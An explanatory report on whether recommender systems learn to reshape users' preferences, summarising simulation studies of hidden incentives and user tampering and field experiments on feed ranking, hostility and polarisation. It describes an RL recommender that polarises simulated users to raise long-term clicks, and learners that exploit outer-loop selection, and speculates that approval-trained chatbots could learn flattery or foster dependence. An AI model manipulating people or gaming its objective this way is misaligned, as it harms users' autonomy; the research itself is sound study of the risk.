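*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting its users better, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. The "auto-induced distributional shift" of the title is a change in a learning system's future inputs caused by its own outputs.

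One such change is in who uses the system. Suppose an app has 100 football fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 100 people with scattered tastes, whose clicks it predicts correctly 50% of the time. If everyone uses the app equally, its accuracy is 70%. If the people with scattered tastes leave, its accuracy rises to 90%, although the model hasn't improved. Accuracy would also rise if those people stayed and became football fans. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision-warning system changes its own future data by preventing crashes, as it is meant to do.

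Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the best-known version of the argument. In *Human Compatible*, he argues that the way to maximise clicks is to make users' preferences more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable (quoted in zdgroff, 2021, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*). In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, at least according to "the mathematical models that we've built", but that the data needed to check this are inaccessible because the platforms hold them.

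A system that maximises clicks gains by changing its users only if their new tastes are easier to satisfy. Predictability alone doesn't increase clicks, since a user who always ignores everything is perfectly predictable. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons some tastes might be easier to satisfy. A platform may have more content for them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

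### Why the horizon matters

Suppose a user watches half of the football clips a feed shows her, however many it shows. At first she watches only 40% of chess clips, but each one she is shown raises that figure by one percentage point, up to 70%. Over 100 clips, a feed of only football gets 50 views and a feed of only chess gets about 65.

A myopic system compares only the next response, 50% against 40%, so it shows football every time. A long-horizon system adds up later responses too, usually with a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, so a view *t* clips from now counts as *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> of a view. The table gives the discounted total for an endless feed of each subject.

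| Discount factor | Football | Chess | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0.50 | 0.40 | Football |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 4.86 | Football |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 10.98 | Chess |

With a factor of 0.95, the system does better by showing her something she likes less now, because she will like it more later. The calculation would be the same for any subject other than chess.

If she had started by watching 51% of chess clips, the myopic system would have shown her chess and increased her interest in the same way. A myopic system can therefore cause a shift, but it does not choose clips for the later gain. Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them. They think it is often better for a system to have neither incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

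### Incentives that stay hidden

Whether a system learns to exploit such a gain depends on its learning method as well as its objective. Krueger and colleagues describe an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance with enough capacity and training, and pursued if it does behave that way. In the app with the football fans, an incentive to drive away the other users is present, because accuracy would rise if they left. The incentive stays hidden if the system learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation. A system that can connect its recommendations with people leaving may still not pursue the incentive, perhaps because departures are too hard to predict.

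Krueger and colleagues built two very simple "unit tests" to see when hidden incentives show up in a system's behaviour. Each test has an intended way to score well and an unintended one that works by changing later data.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for the current step is zero for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected loss now but removes the other number's variance from the next loss, so it lowers the total loss if that variance is large enough.

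The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent is set to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the agent has found the long-term gain.

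Ordinary learning methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the rewards were the same and each learner was still myopic. Population-based training compares scores after several steps. By then, a learner that happened to cooperate may have a higher score, so the method copies it.

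Even without an outer loop, a learner set to count only immediate rewards may not behave myopically. Krueger and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. Rewards are higher after the agent has cooperated, and an agent that usually repeats its last move does most of its cooperating then, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. These failures needed starting conditions that favoured cooperation, including one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without it, the agent always learned to defect.

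Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the later benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, so the first gains no advantage when the outer loop compares scores. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learning, although with small populations and very frequent copying, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

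### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits, the system chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more likely to return if the top article interested them. Their interest in the top article's topic also rises, whether or not they clicked on it. This rise represents the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem more accurate.

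The researchers ran twenty recommenders, each with its own copy of the user population, and repeated the experiment twenty times with and without population-based training, whose outer loop copied the recommenders that predicted clicks most accurately. With this training, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single type of user typically came to dominate the site within a few hundred steps.

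Faster learning might have caused the faster drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same accuracy. The systems with population-based training caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The threshold is specific to this simulation, so it doesn't indicate how accurate a real recommender would have to be to do so.

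The set-up suggests how this could happen without any system planning it. A recommender's accuracy depends partly on how predictable its users have become. The outer loop copies the most accurate recommenders, so it also favours those that have narrowed their users' interests or lost the users who were hard to predict.

Context swapping didn't work here because, once the populations had diverged, the best recommendations for one were wrong for the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and didn't significantly change the drift when there was one. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so their finding is only that the outer loop can increase it. The increase appeared only when the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than the users' interests.

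### An agent that polarises its users

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training a system to maximise rewards over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine what a recommender trained this way could do in a political news feed. They use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender manipulates users' opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement.

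By their definition, a system is exploiting user tampering if it would make different recommendations in at least one situation had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users want.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, an agent makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media could increase polarisation.

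Showing a right-wing post to the strong left user therefore immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks. But if such posts eventually raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%, each later left-wing post gets up to 0.35 more expected clicks.

An agent trained by Q-learning found this strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It did not use the strategy on the centrist user, since the simulation gave it no way to polarise her. The same pattern appeared with users who were not in the training.

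A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended the first ten posts at random and then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for this reason, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though a similarly rewarding alternative existed. But it also means that the agent gained little from tampering, even in an environment designed to make it possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges towards the best policy, so even a small advantage could determine which policy the agent learned. In a real feed, where the data is far noisier, an advantage that small might never affect what the system learns.

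### Putting a price on the shift

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, ask what a company could do before releasing a new recommender. Engagement figures would not help, because they don't account for changes in preferences. A user might watch 60% of the chess videos she sees in January, lose interest in chess, and watch 60% of the cooking videos she sees in June. Her engagement is the same in both months, so a system could replace all her interests and still score well.

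Carroll and colleagues propose using existing logs to forecast how people's preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet. They train a model on the lists that earlier recommenders showed and the items people chose from them. The model estimates each person's preferences at the next step, and an assumed rule turns those preferences into a predicted choice. The model is trained to match these predictions to the real choices. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a list for a simulated person, simulate the choice, add it to the person's history and repeat.

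They then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes in preferences they are willing to trust. One is no change from the person's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the recommender showed random items, which they use as a stand-in for having no recommender. A system that pushes preferences far from these would need closer examination.

A company can also build this comparison into training. Let *r*(*u*) be the value of the item a person chooses, judged by the preferences *u*. The system then maximises the expected total of:

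*r*(*u*<sub>now</sub>) + *ν*<sub>1</sub> × *r*(*u*<sub>initial</sub>) + *ν*<sub>2</sub> × *r*(*u*<sub>random feed</sub>)

The numbers *ν*<sub>1</sub> and *ν*<sub>2</sub> set how much the safe shifts count. If both are 1, an item worth 0.9 to the person she has become, 0.1 to the person she was and 0.2 to the person a random feed would have produced scores 1.2. An item worth 0.6 to each of the three scores 1.8, so the system gains more by showing the second item, although it is less engaging now.

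Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who started with similar tastes. They designed the simulation so that users with certain other tastes chose less randomly, which let a system raise engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows the average total value of users' choices under four systems.

| Preferences used to judge the choices | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
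|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, as changed by the system | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system had the highest engagement, but what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic system also shifted its users' preferences, but by less.

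The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would be unlikely to agree. They also rank the systems by the sum of the three rows, which the penalised systems were trained on, so those systems' better results are partly circular.

In these runs the researchers used the true rules of the simulation, which no company would have for real people. The penalty still worked when they trained on the forecasting model instead, but the model overrated the unpenalised long-horizon system. It estimated the value of users' choices, judged by their initial preferences, at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the systems correctly, but a company relying on such a model could underestimate how much it was changing people.

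The choice of safe shifts is also debatable. A random feed reflects whatever the library contains, which may be mostly junk. Someone who discovers chess through a recommendation and loves it has moved away from her initial preferences, so the method may penalise a change she is glad of. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless systems. Russell pointed out in the World Economic Forum interview that even reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, so a ban on changing them can't be right. He thinks moral philosophy doesn't yet have a good account of which changes are acceptable.

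*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits instead of a penalty. It would limit how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over a period, relative to a baseline policy. This would allow slow change while preventing sudden change, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

### Long horizons in real feeds

Platforms have used reinforcement learning in live recommenders for years. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe one at YouTube that selects candidates from millions of videos. A recommendation at time *t* gets credit for everything that follows it:

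*R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γr*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

Each *r* is an immediate reward, such as watch time. Training makes recommendations with a high *R* more likely. Because the data come from older recommenders, Chen and colleagues weight each record by the probability that the new system would make that recommendation, divided by the probability that the old ones would. Reweighting a log by the chance of exposure follows the same principle.

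The correction covers only the current recommendation, so later rewards still depend on what the older systems showed next. These records should therefore make it hard to learn a strategy like that of Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent, in which an unpopular post increases the total reward only if the right posts follow it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several recommendations in a row. That should improve long-term estimates in general and also make such strategies easier to learn.

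Another difficulty is that users choose from a list, and the number of possible lists is enormous. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, solve this with a method called SlateQ, which estimates the long-term value of each item separately and weights these values by how likely the user is to choose each item from the list. In a live test on the YouTube homepage, SlateQ increased engagement significantly compared with recommendations chosen only for their immediate value. Ie and colleagues focus on value within a single session, and note that very long horizons, such as a user's whole lifetime on a platform, are often a problem for reinforcement learning.

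*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, trained to shorten the time between users leaving the app and opening it again. Training also used immediate rewards such as watch time. At each request, the system sets eight weights for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. The system can therefore adjust the weights for each user at each request, whereas X publishes one set of weights for such a sum.

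A live test compared this system with an automated search for good weights. After 100 days, the system's users opened the app 0.45% more often, and it had 0.2% more daily active users. The share of users returning the next day was 0.053% higher. Cai and colleagues consider even 0.01% a significant gain in retention on a platform of this size.

Its horizon is still fairly short. The discount factor is 0.95 per session, so a return 14 sessions away counts about half as much as the next one. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 14 sessions take less than three days. A new habit of checking the app could produce returns within that time, but a change in taste that took months would hardly count.

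More recent systems have continued in this direction:

- *RecoMind* (2025) compared a policy trained on whole sessions with one that chose the best next step, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The number of videos watched rose by 8.85%, and the number watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%.
- *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that rewards the long-term relationship between a user and a creator. On the short-video feed, it raised daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%.
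- *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) added predictions of whether users will return to an item to Pinterest's ranking. In a two-month test with around 12 million users in each group, the number of active users rose by about 0.1%.
- *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also from Pinterest, rewards recommendations for what users do later, and tracks daily, weekly and monthly active users over three to four weeks.

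These gains alone don't show how the systems achieved them. A long-horizon system can keep people longer by switching subjects before they get bored, or by trying a subject they might already like. Ie and colleagues mention such probing as a benefit of planning ahead, and it doesn't require anyone's tastes to change.

### What the simulations assume

In each simulation of tampering, the researchers designed users that the system could change. In the news simulation, interest in a topic always rose, and in Kasirzadeh and Evans's, opposing posts polarised users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, went further and rewarded agents for manipulating simulated users, but he states that his thesis is not meant to prove that this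 happens now. The simulations are good evidence that a learner can find such a gain when one exists, but not of how large the gain is with real people.

zdgroff doubts that it is large enough to matter. Changing people is hard, so any benefit from making them more predictable may disappear among random variation and the much bigger benefit of showing them what they already like. A commenter in the same discussion, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation for extreme recommendations. If people click on extreme political posts straight away, a system that maximises the next click will show them more, and they may become more extreme as a side effect. The system would then gain nothing from the change.

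Both explanations predict the same extreme feeds and radicalised users, so examples of these can't show which explanation is right. To decide, we would need to know whether training would choose the same posts if those posts left people's views unchanged, which is essentially Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The live results above don't answer the question because they measure use of the product.

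A platform could start by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a long-horizon version for several months, then showing both groups the same random selection of items. zdgroff suggested a similar comparison between people who had used a recommender and people who hadn't. If the long-horizon group's choices were narrower or more predictable than the myopic group's, the longer horizon would have caused the difference. The platform would still need to find out whether that difference contributed to the gain in engagement, for instance by checking whether the gain was concentrated among the people whose choices had changed most.

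### Company tests as an outer loop

A platform with a myopic ranking model may still select for long-term changes in its users, because the company compares versions of the software and keeps the one that people return to. This is an inference from how companies choose software, and its main support comes from simulations by Krueger and colleagues. The simulations used population-based training, which also tries several versions and copies the best performers, regardless of why they did well.

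A/B tests have two of the features that let the outer loop find hidden incentives in those simulations. They often measure later behaviour, such as the number of active users. The same people also usually stay with one version throughout a test, so a version that changes its users in the first week benefits from that change in the third. Context swapping removed this advantage in the simulations.

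Some companies automate the choice of ranking weights. Kuaishou's earlier method, which Cai and colleagues describe as widely used, repeatedly tries different sets of weights and searches further around those that worked best. If return visits count in its measure of success, it will favour weights that bring people back, including weights that do so by changing what people want.

But this outer loop is probably weak. In the prisoner's dilemma test, myopic learners failed more often when the population was large and the intervals were short, whereas a company typically compares a few versions over weeks. Engineers also design those versions for other reasons, so few probably differ much in how they change people. A test can miss slow effects, too. Yandex compared its versions for a week, while the increase in late-night use that Luo and colleagues measured lasted at least two months.

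The changes a company selects for also depend on the metric it uses to compare versions. Average minutes per remaining user can favour a version that drives light users away. The number of active users avoids that problem but still favours a version that strengthens people's habit of opening the app. If A/B tests do select for changes in users, those changes are most likely to be habits, since habits can form during a test and directly affect the number of returning users.

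### Chatbots trained on approval

The argument also applies to chatbots that learn from users' ratings. Krueger and colleagues warn that any system trained on human feedback can score better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Flattery may earn a good rating immediately, so a myopic learner could come to flatter users even if it gains nothing from changing them. If training instead counts approval over a long conversation, or the company keeps the version that people return to most, a chatbot can also gain by making users more dependent on it or less critical of its answers. A chatbot may have more ways to do this than a recommender, because it writes new text for each person instead of choosing from what others have made.

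## Whether the loop treats all viewpoints alike

A ranking formula with no term for viewpoint gives two sides of a dispute equal exposure only if their posts are equally likely to produce the behaviour it counts.

Suppose a town is arguing about a new bypass, and supporters and opponents have each written 100 posts. An angry post from either side has a 5% chance of drawing a reply from a given reader, and a calm post has a 2% chance. The road would run past the opponents' houses, so 50 of their posts are angry, compared with 20 of the supporters'. If the feed has room for 70 posts and ranks them by predicted replies, it shows the 70 angry ones. Opponents get 50 of the 70 places, or 71%, but supporters would have done as well as opponents if they had written as many angry posts.

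If the supporters then become just as angry, there are 100 angry posts for 70 places, and each side gets about 35. Someone checking the feed for political bias would find none, but neither side's calm posts would appear.

Novelty and group loyalty can work the same way. A claim may get clicks because readers haven't met it before, and people may like a post because it praises their side. The size of each side also matters. If 70% of the app's users oppose the bypass and everyone responds mainly to their own side, opponents' posts will get roughly 70% of the exposure. An audit of a real feed therefore has to check whether the ranking favours one side and whether it favours a style, such as hostility, that any side can use.

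### Hostile posts and attention

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts hold people's attention. For six weeks, a browser extension randomly removed toxic content from people's feeds on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), which describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that lower exposure to toxic content reduced both the time people spent on the platforms and the number of advertisements they saw. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious. A system that ranks by time spent could therefore promote toxic posts even if it had no information about toxicity.

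Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured what Twitter's engagement ranking selected. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

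The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets differed from one another. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24, and reading them made people feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. All these political effects appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

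Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided. But users chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents.

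The study didn't change anyone's actual feed, so it couldn't measure time spent. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own tests, in which people spent more time with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed.

### Facebook and Instagram without their ranking

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual ranking. The experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, was a collaboration between academics and Meta. About 40,000 people volunteered, according to Taipei Times' *Do social media echo chambers deepen political polarization* (2023).

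People with the usual ranking spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The chronological feed reduced use by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). The Taipei Times wrongly reported a fall of about half.

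On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% less uncivil content than the algorithmic feed, 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, the last from a low base of 2.6% of the feed. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* attributes the increase in untrustworthy content to Meta's practice of demoting sources that repeatedly share misinformation. The experiment therefore tested Meta's whole system, including its rules about content, and can't show what engagement ranking would do without those rules.

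*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that sources sharing the user's politics supplied 53.7% of the ranked Facebook feed and 48.1% of the chronological one. Sources from the other side supplied 20.7% of the ranked feed and 18.7% of the chronological one. Ranking therefore raised both shares by nearly the same proportion, about 12% and 11%, at the expense of sources without a clear slant. This resembles the second version of the bypass example, in which neither side gains on the other but the calm posts lose.

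Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on people's positions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one). A companion experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months, with no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

These results count against the idea that a ranked feed keeps people polarised from week to week, so that their views would soften soon after it stopped. They are weaker evidence about its effects over many years, because participants had used ranked feeds before the study. Their friends also still had ranked feeds, which could affect what those friends saw and passed on.

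Another study in the project followed links to political news among 208 million US Facebook users. It compared the people who could have seen each link with those who did see it and those who clicked, liked, shared or commented. Liberal and conservative audiences were more separate at each successive stage. Far more links had almost exclusively conservative audiences than almost exclusively liberal ones. The study was observational, and Iyer reports that both the algorithm and people's own behaviour contributed to the separation. Such an imbalance can begin before any ranking, with what publishers produce and which pages people follow.

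### Switching X's ranking on and off

Most feed experiments remove a ranking that people already use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also studied people who had not been using one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users, 24% of whom had been using the chronological feed, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people.

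A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. The table shows how often several kinds of post appeared.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
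| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The ranking promoted activists on both sides, especially those on the user's own side. It also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. After adjusting for differences between users, conservative posts became about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common, though liberal posts were still nearly twice as frequent.

Part of this tilt may come from the treatment of news. Posts from liberal news outlets fell from 8.5% of the feed to 3.7%, and posts from conservative outlets fell from 3.2% to 1.3%, so the demotion of news removed more liberal material than conservative. A formula could demote news without considering politics, for example if people reply less to headlines than to opinions. But Gauthier and colleagues could not see why posts were ranked as they were, and they note that such effects may depend on the preferences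 of a platform's owner. They also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, so the tilt did not begin with Elon Musk's purchase of the company.

The results partly support Gregor Wiedemann's claim that X's trained model favours right-wing extremist content and conspiracy theories. They show that an older version of the system favoured conservative content in general. They don't cover the model X introduced in 2026.

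Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 82.1% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The study did not directly measure time spent.

Their political attitudes also became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The change seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents. Party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change, which is consistent with the results from Facebook and Instagram.

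Switching the ranking off did not reverse any of this. On an index of all the policy and news questions, people who switched it on moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions, while those who switched it off moved 0.02 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison for switching off included about three times as many people, so a reversal of the same size would very probably have shown up.

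Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, 11.7% of those who had switched to it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. The switchers' chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Ranking had led people to follow accounts that would keep appearing after they turned it off. If the same thing happens elsewhere, a chronological feed is a poor guide to what people would see if ranking had never existed, because earlier rankings influenced which accounts they follow. Both Milli and colleagues' comparison and the Meta experiment would then understate the ranking's effect.

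Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default. The results held up when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and education, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

### Re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility

A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and these changes could have had opposite effects on attitudes. Researchers can better isolate the effect of hostility by keeping the platform's ranking and moving only certain posts.

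In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move posts in people's X feeds that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that seeing fewer such posts for ten days narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

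Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a longer test, with 9,386 people using Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, participants saw either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic ones. A third added news from reliable sources. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value, and the fifth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

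Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the United States. The evidence is fairly weak, because the result only passes the 5% significance level, polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The estimated effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, but the alternatives shared a control group, so an unusual result in that group would have affected all five comparisons.

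Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If the rise is real, X's ranking was showing people divisive posts even though this didn't maximise their time on the platform, possibly because it gives replies far more weight than time. However, the extension recorded only desktop use, so some of the extra time could have shifted from people's phones.

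### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Half were shown two recommendations that agreed with the previous video and two that disagreed, while the rest were shown three that agreed and one that disagreed.

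The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people watched that matched their own side, by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Their opinions barely changed. Most effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, assigning people increasingly extreme videos also did not produce the large changes that the "rabbit hole" idea predicts.

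The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over months, or strong effects on a few people. They are more informative about how slanted recommendations affect time spent. Such recommendations added 7.3 minutes for people with moderate views who started with a liberal video about the minimum wage, but cut 4.9 minutes for moderates who started with a conservative video about gun control. Liu, Hu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in their samples leaned somewhat liberal.

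If so, a system that ranked by watch time would come to show this audience more liberal videos after a liberal one and a more balanced mix after a conservative one. With a conservative-leaning audience, it would presumably do the opposite. The objective would be the same in both cases, and the political tilt would come from the viewers.

### What automated accounts can and can't measure

Researchers can also study a recommender without recruiting participants. They create accounts, have software watch videos on particular subjects, and record how the recommendations change. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* cites a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman as evidence that liking a video on TikTok affects what the app recommends next.

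Liu, Hu and colleagues summarise several YouTube audits that looked more closely at politics. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, although extremity increased only slightly from one recommendation to the next. Brown and colleagues asked real people to log in to their own accounts and click on the recommendation in a given position, such as the first or second. The recommendations matched people's politics only modestly and leaned centre-right for everyone, including liberals.

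Automated accounts can exaggerate how closely a feed follows its user, because they are far more consistent than people. Suppose 10 of the 100 videos in a feed are about running. An automated account watches those 10 and skips everything else, so running makes up 100% of its viewing. A keen runner watches 6 of the 10 and 27 of the other 90, so running makes up 18% of her viewing. If the system fills the next feed in proportion to past viewing, the automated account will see only running videos, while the runner will see 18 in 100. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani point out that accounts which click at random can also overstate how often a system recommends extreme content.

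Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this with "counterfactual bots". Each bot first copied a real person's viewing history, then picked only from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The researchers compared what the bot watched with what the person went on to watch. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*, the bots watched less partisan content on average than the people they were based on. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author quoted in Brown's (2024) *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, concluded that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. When a bot with an extreme history began watching moderate videos, its recommendations soon moved away from extreme content.

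This is good evidence that people who watch partisan videos on YouTube are not just accepting whatever it offers. But the design takes as given whatever tastes each person has when the bot takes over. If earlier recommendations helped form those tastes, the comparison would count that influence as the person's own preference. Bots also have no tastes that could change, so researchers can use them to measure how a system responds to a viewer, but not how its recommendations affect the viewer.

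### Creators who make more of what the ranking rewards

In the bypass example, all of the supporters' exposure went to their 20 angry posts and none to their 80 calm ones. A supporter who wants people to read her next post therefore has a reason to make it angrier. This creates a second, slower loop, in which the ranking affects what people post and so which posts are available to rank later.

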